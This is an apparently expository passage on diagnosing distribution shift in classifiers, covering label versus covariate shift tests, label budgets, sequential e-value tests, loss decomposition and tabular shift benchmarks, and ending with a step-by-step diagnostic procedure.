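The credit data covered Brazilian consumers from August 2019 to May 2020, with 20,000 records per month. The label was whether a consumer would fall 30 days behind on a debt payment in the next three months. KL(X) and KL(X|Y) grew from the start, so the data did not fit pure label shift. From February 2020, when the labels began to cover the pandemic, KL(X,Y) grew faster than both, so by the decomposition KL(Y|X) and KL(Y) must also have grown. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that longer payment periods and lower interest rates may explain this. Neither a density ratio nor a class ratio alone could correct for such a shift.

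### How many target labels are enough

A test that fails to reject does not prove that a distribution stayed the same. Each mixture of MNIST and USPS had only about 310 test images, or about 31 per digit, so the test could have missed a modest change in the posterior.

Rare classes make this worse. Suppose 10% of the target is positive and the positives' average input has moved by half a standard deviation, while the negatives are unchanged. A hundred random target labels would include about ten positives. Even if the source were known perfectly, a test comparing class averages at the 5% level would detect the change about 35% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 31 positives, and so about 310 labels, or 3,100 if positives were 1% of the target. KL(X|Y) also gives the rare class little weight. In this example it is 0.0125, compared with 0.1125 if the negatives had moved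 by the same amount instead.

The developer can find more positives by labelling inputs that the classifier scores highly. Selecting by x preserves p(y|x), so the test of p(y|x) remains valid for those inputs. But it distorts p(x|y), so the test of p(x|y) requires a random sample or a correction for the selection.

Choosing between two fully specified explanations takes far fewer labels. In the two-Gaussian example, if label shift is true, each random target label adds an average of 0.173 nats of evidence for it over covariate shift, which is KL(Y|X). After about 27 labels, the observed labels would typically be 100 times as likely under label shift as under covariate shift. About nine labels would be enough near x = 1.10, where label shift predicts 50% positives and covariate shift predicts 90%. This comparison cannot rule out a third explanation, such as a new instrument.

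### Combining labels with predictions

Target labels often arrive gradually, while unlabelled inputs are plentiful. Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, use both in a test that the developer can check after every batch. It can test whether the share of positives has risen, for example, as follows:

1. Fit a model to the batch's labelled examples and predict the labels of its unlabelled inputs.
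2. Calculate a score K₀ that increases with the number of predicted positives.
3. Repeat both steps on M datasets drawn from the null distribution, in which nothing has changed, to get scores K₁ to K_M.
4. Calculate e = (M + 1)K₀ / (K₀ + K₁ + … + K_M).
5. Multiply the values of e from all batches so far, and reject the null hypothesis if the product exceeds 20.

If nothing has changed, e averages at most 1, and the chance that the product ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%. With M = 99 and scores twice the null average, each batch gives e ≈ 1.98, so the test would reject after five batches. The 5% bound holds however inaccurate the predictions are, though better predictions can help the test reject sooner.

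The test requires samples from the null distribution, or a good approximation to it, and an assumption about the type of shift. Tenzer and colleagues assume that p(x|y) is fixed when they attribute a change to p(y), and that p(x) is fixed when they attribute it to p(y|x). The second assumption was false for all three targets in the table of divergences. The test therefore cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. It is better suited to monitoring class proportions once the developer has other grounds for assuming label shift.

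### Splitting a drop in performance

A large divergence between the source and target distributions can do little harm, and a small one can matter if it falls near the decision boundary. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) measures the shift's effect on a model's loss rather than the size of the divergence. The method needs enough target labels to evaluate a model, but fewer than it would take to train one.

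Write R_p(x) and R_q(x) for the model's average loss at x in the source and the target. The two can be compared only where both domains have data, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution r(x) proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). The change in loss from source to target is then the sum of three terms:

- E_r[R_p] − E_p[R_p], the effect of moving from source inputs to shared inputs
- E_r[R_q − R_p], the effect of the changed posterior on shared inputs
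- E_q[R_q] − E_r[R_q], the effect of moving from shared inputs to target inputs.

A domain classifier supplies the weights for estimating averages over r(x). With equal numbers of source and target examples, each example's weight is proportional to the classifier's probability that it came from the other domain. These weights are bounded, unlike ordinary density ratios.

Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia but 61% in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which differs between the states and affects employment, and their method correctly attributed much of the loss to a change in the posterior. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without training on Maryland labels. In another test, the training data contained too many people aged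 25 or under. The method attributed the loss to a change in the inputs, and reweighting the data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

They also applied the method to the learned features of DANN on satellite images. Compared with ordinary training, DANN lost less accuracy from changes in the features but more from changes in the relation between features and labels, so it did no better overall. The theory of domain-aligned representations predicts this trade-off.

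However, a drop in performance is an unreliable guide to whether a classifier needs correction. In the two-Gaussian example, the threshold of zero has an error of 15.9% in both the source and the target because the three terms, about +1.0, +4.1 and −5.1 percentage points, cancel. A developer who looked only at the total would miss the changed posterior, although correcting for it would cut the error to 7.0%.

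### Which shifts occur in tabular data

Two large studies of natural shifts in tabular data seem to conflict on which kind of shift matters most. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined five datasets and 60,000 combinations of methods and settings. Changes in p(y|x) were the most common, although research concentrates on changes in p(x). Methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of model and its settings mattered more than the choice of uncertainty set.

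*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tested 19 methods on 15 tasks, including predicting hospital readmission and loan repayment. The loss of accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with the change in class proportions, but no clear relation to the paper's measures of change in p(x) or p(y|x).

The two findings are compatible because, when classes overlap, label shift changes both p(y) and p(y|x), so the same shift could count towards either result. Neither finding shows how often p(x|y) stays fixed, which the standard corrections for label shift assume. The correlation may also be partly mechanical. A model that always predicts "negative" loses 40 percentage points of accuracy when negatives fall from 90% to 50% of cases, whatever happens to the inputs. Gardner and colleagues chose only tasks on which strong models had a significant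 accuracy gap, so their sample does not represent all shifts.

Methods meant to withstand changes in class proportions did not close the gap in TableShift and often lowered accuracy in both domains. But the benchmark gave them no target data, not even unlabelled inputs, so it tested worst-case training of the kind AdvShift uses and provides no evidence about BBSE or EM.

### A diagnostic procedure

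A developer can combine these sources of evidence, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Causal prior.** Ask whether the labels cause the inputs, how examples entered each dataset, and whether anyone changed the instruments or the labelling rules. Use the answers to judge how likely each type of shift is.
2. **Mixture test.** Check whether the unlabelled target inputs rule out label shift.
3. **Target labels.** Label a small random sample of the target and set part of it aside for the final comparison.
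4. **Conditional tests.** Test both p(y|x) and p(x|y) on the rest of the sample, and compare the sizes of the two divergences.
5. **Comparison.** Apply the plausible corrections and compare their errors on the labels set aside.

The random sample also provides a check on the estimated class proportions. With the new instrument, BBSE estimated the share of positives at 17.7% when the true share was 10%. An estimate from a hundred random labels would have a standard error of three percentage points, which is usually precise enough to cast doubt on BBSE's figure.

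The table shows how to interpret the conditional tests.

| p(y\|x) | p(x\|y) | Interpretation | Corrections to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | No change found | Consistent with label shift | Class ratios |
| No change found | Changed | Consistent with covariate shift | None, or density ratios if the model is too simple |
| Changed | Changed | Neither assumption holds exactly | Class ratios if KL(X\|Y) is small, estimates within subgroups, or retraining on target labels |
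| No change found | No change found | Little shift, too few labels, or classes that barely overlap | None, unless the causal prior is strong |

The final comparison matters most when the tests are inconclusive, and it can need few labels. Two classifiers can differ in accuracy only through the inputs on which they disagree, so the developer can label just those. In the two-Gaussian example, the thresholds of 0 and 1.10 disagree on about 16% of target inputs, and 1.10 classifies 77% of those correctly. Detecting this difference with 80% probability would take about 150 labels on randomly chosen target inputs, but only about 25 on inputs where the two disagree.
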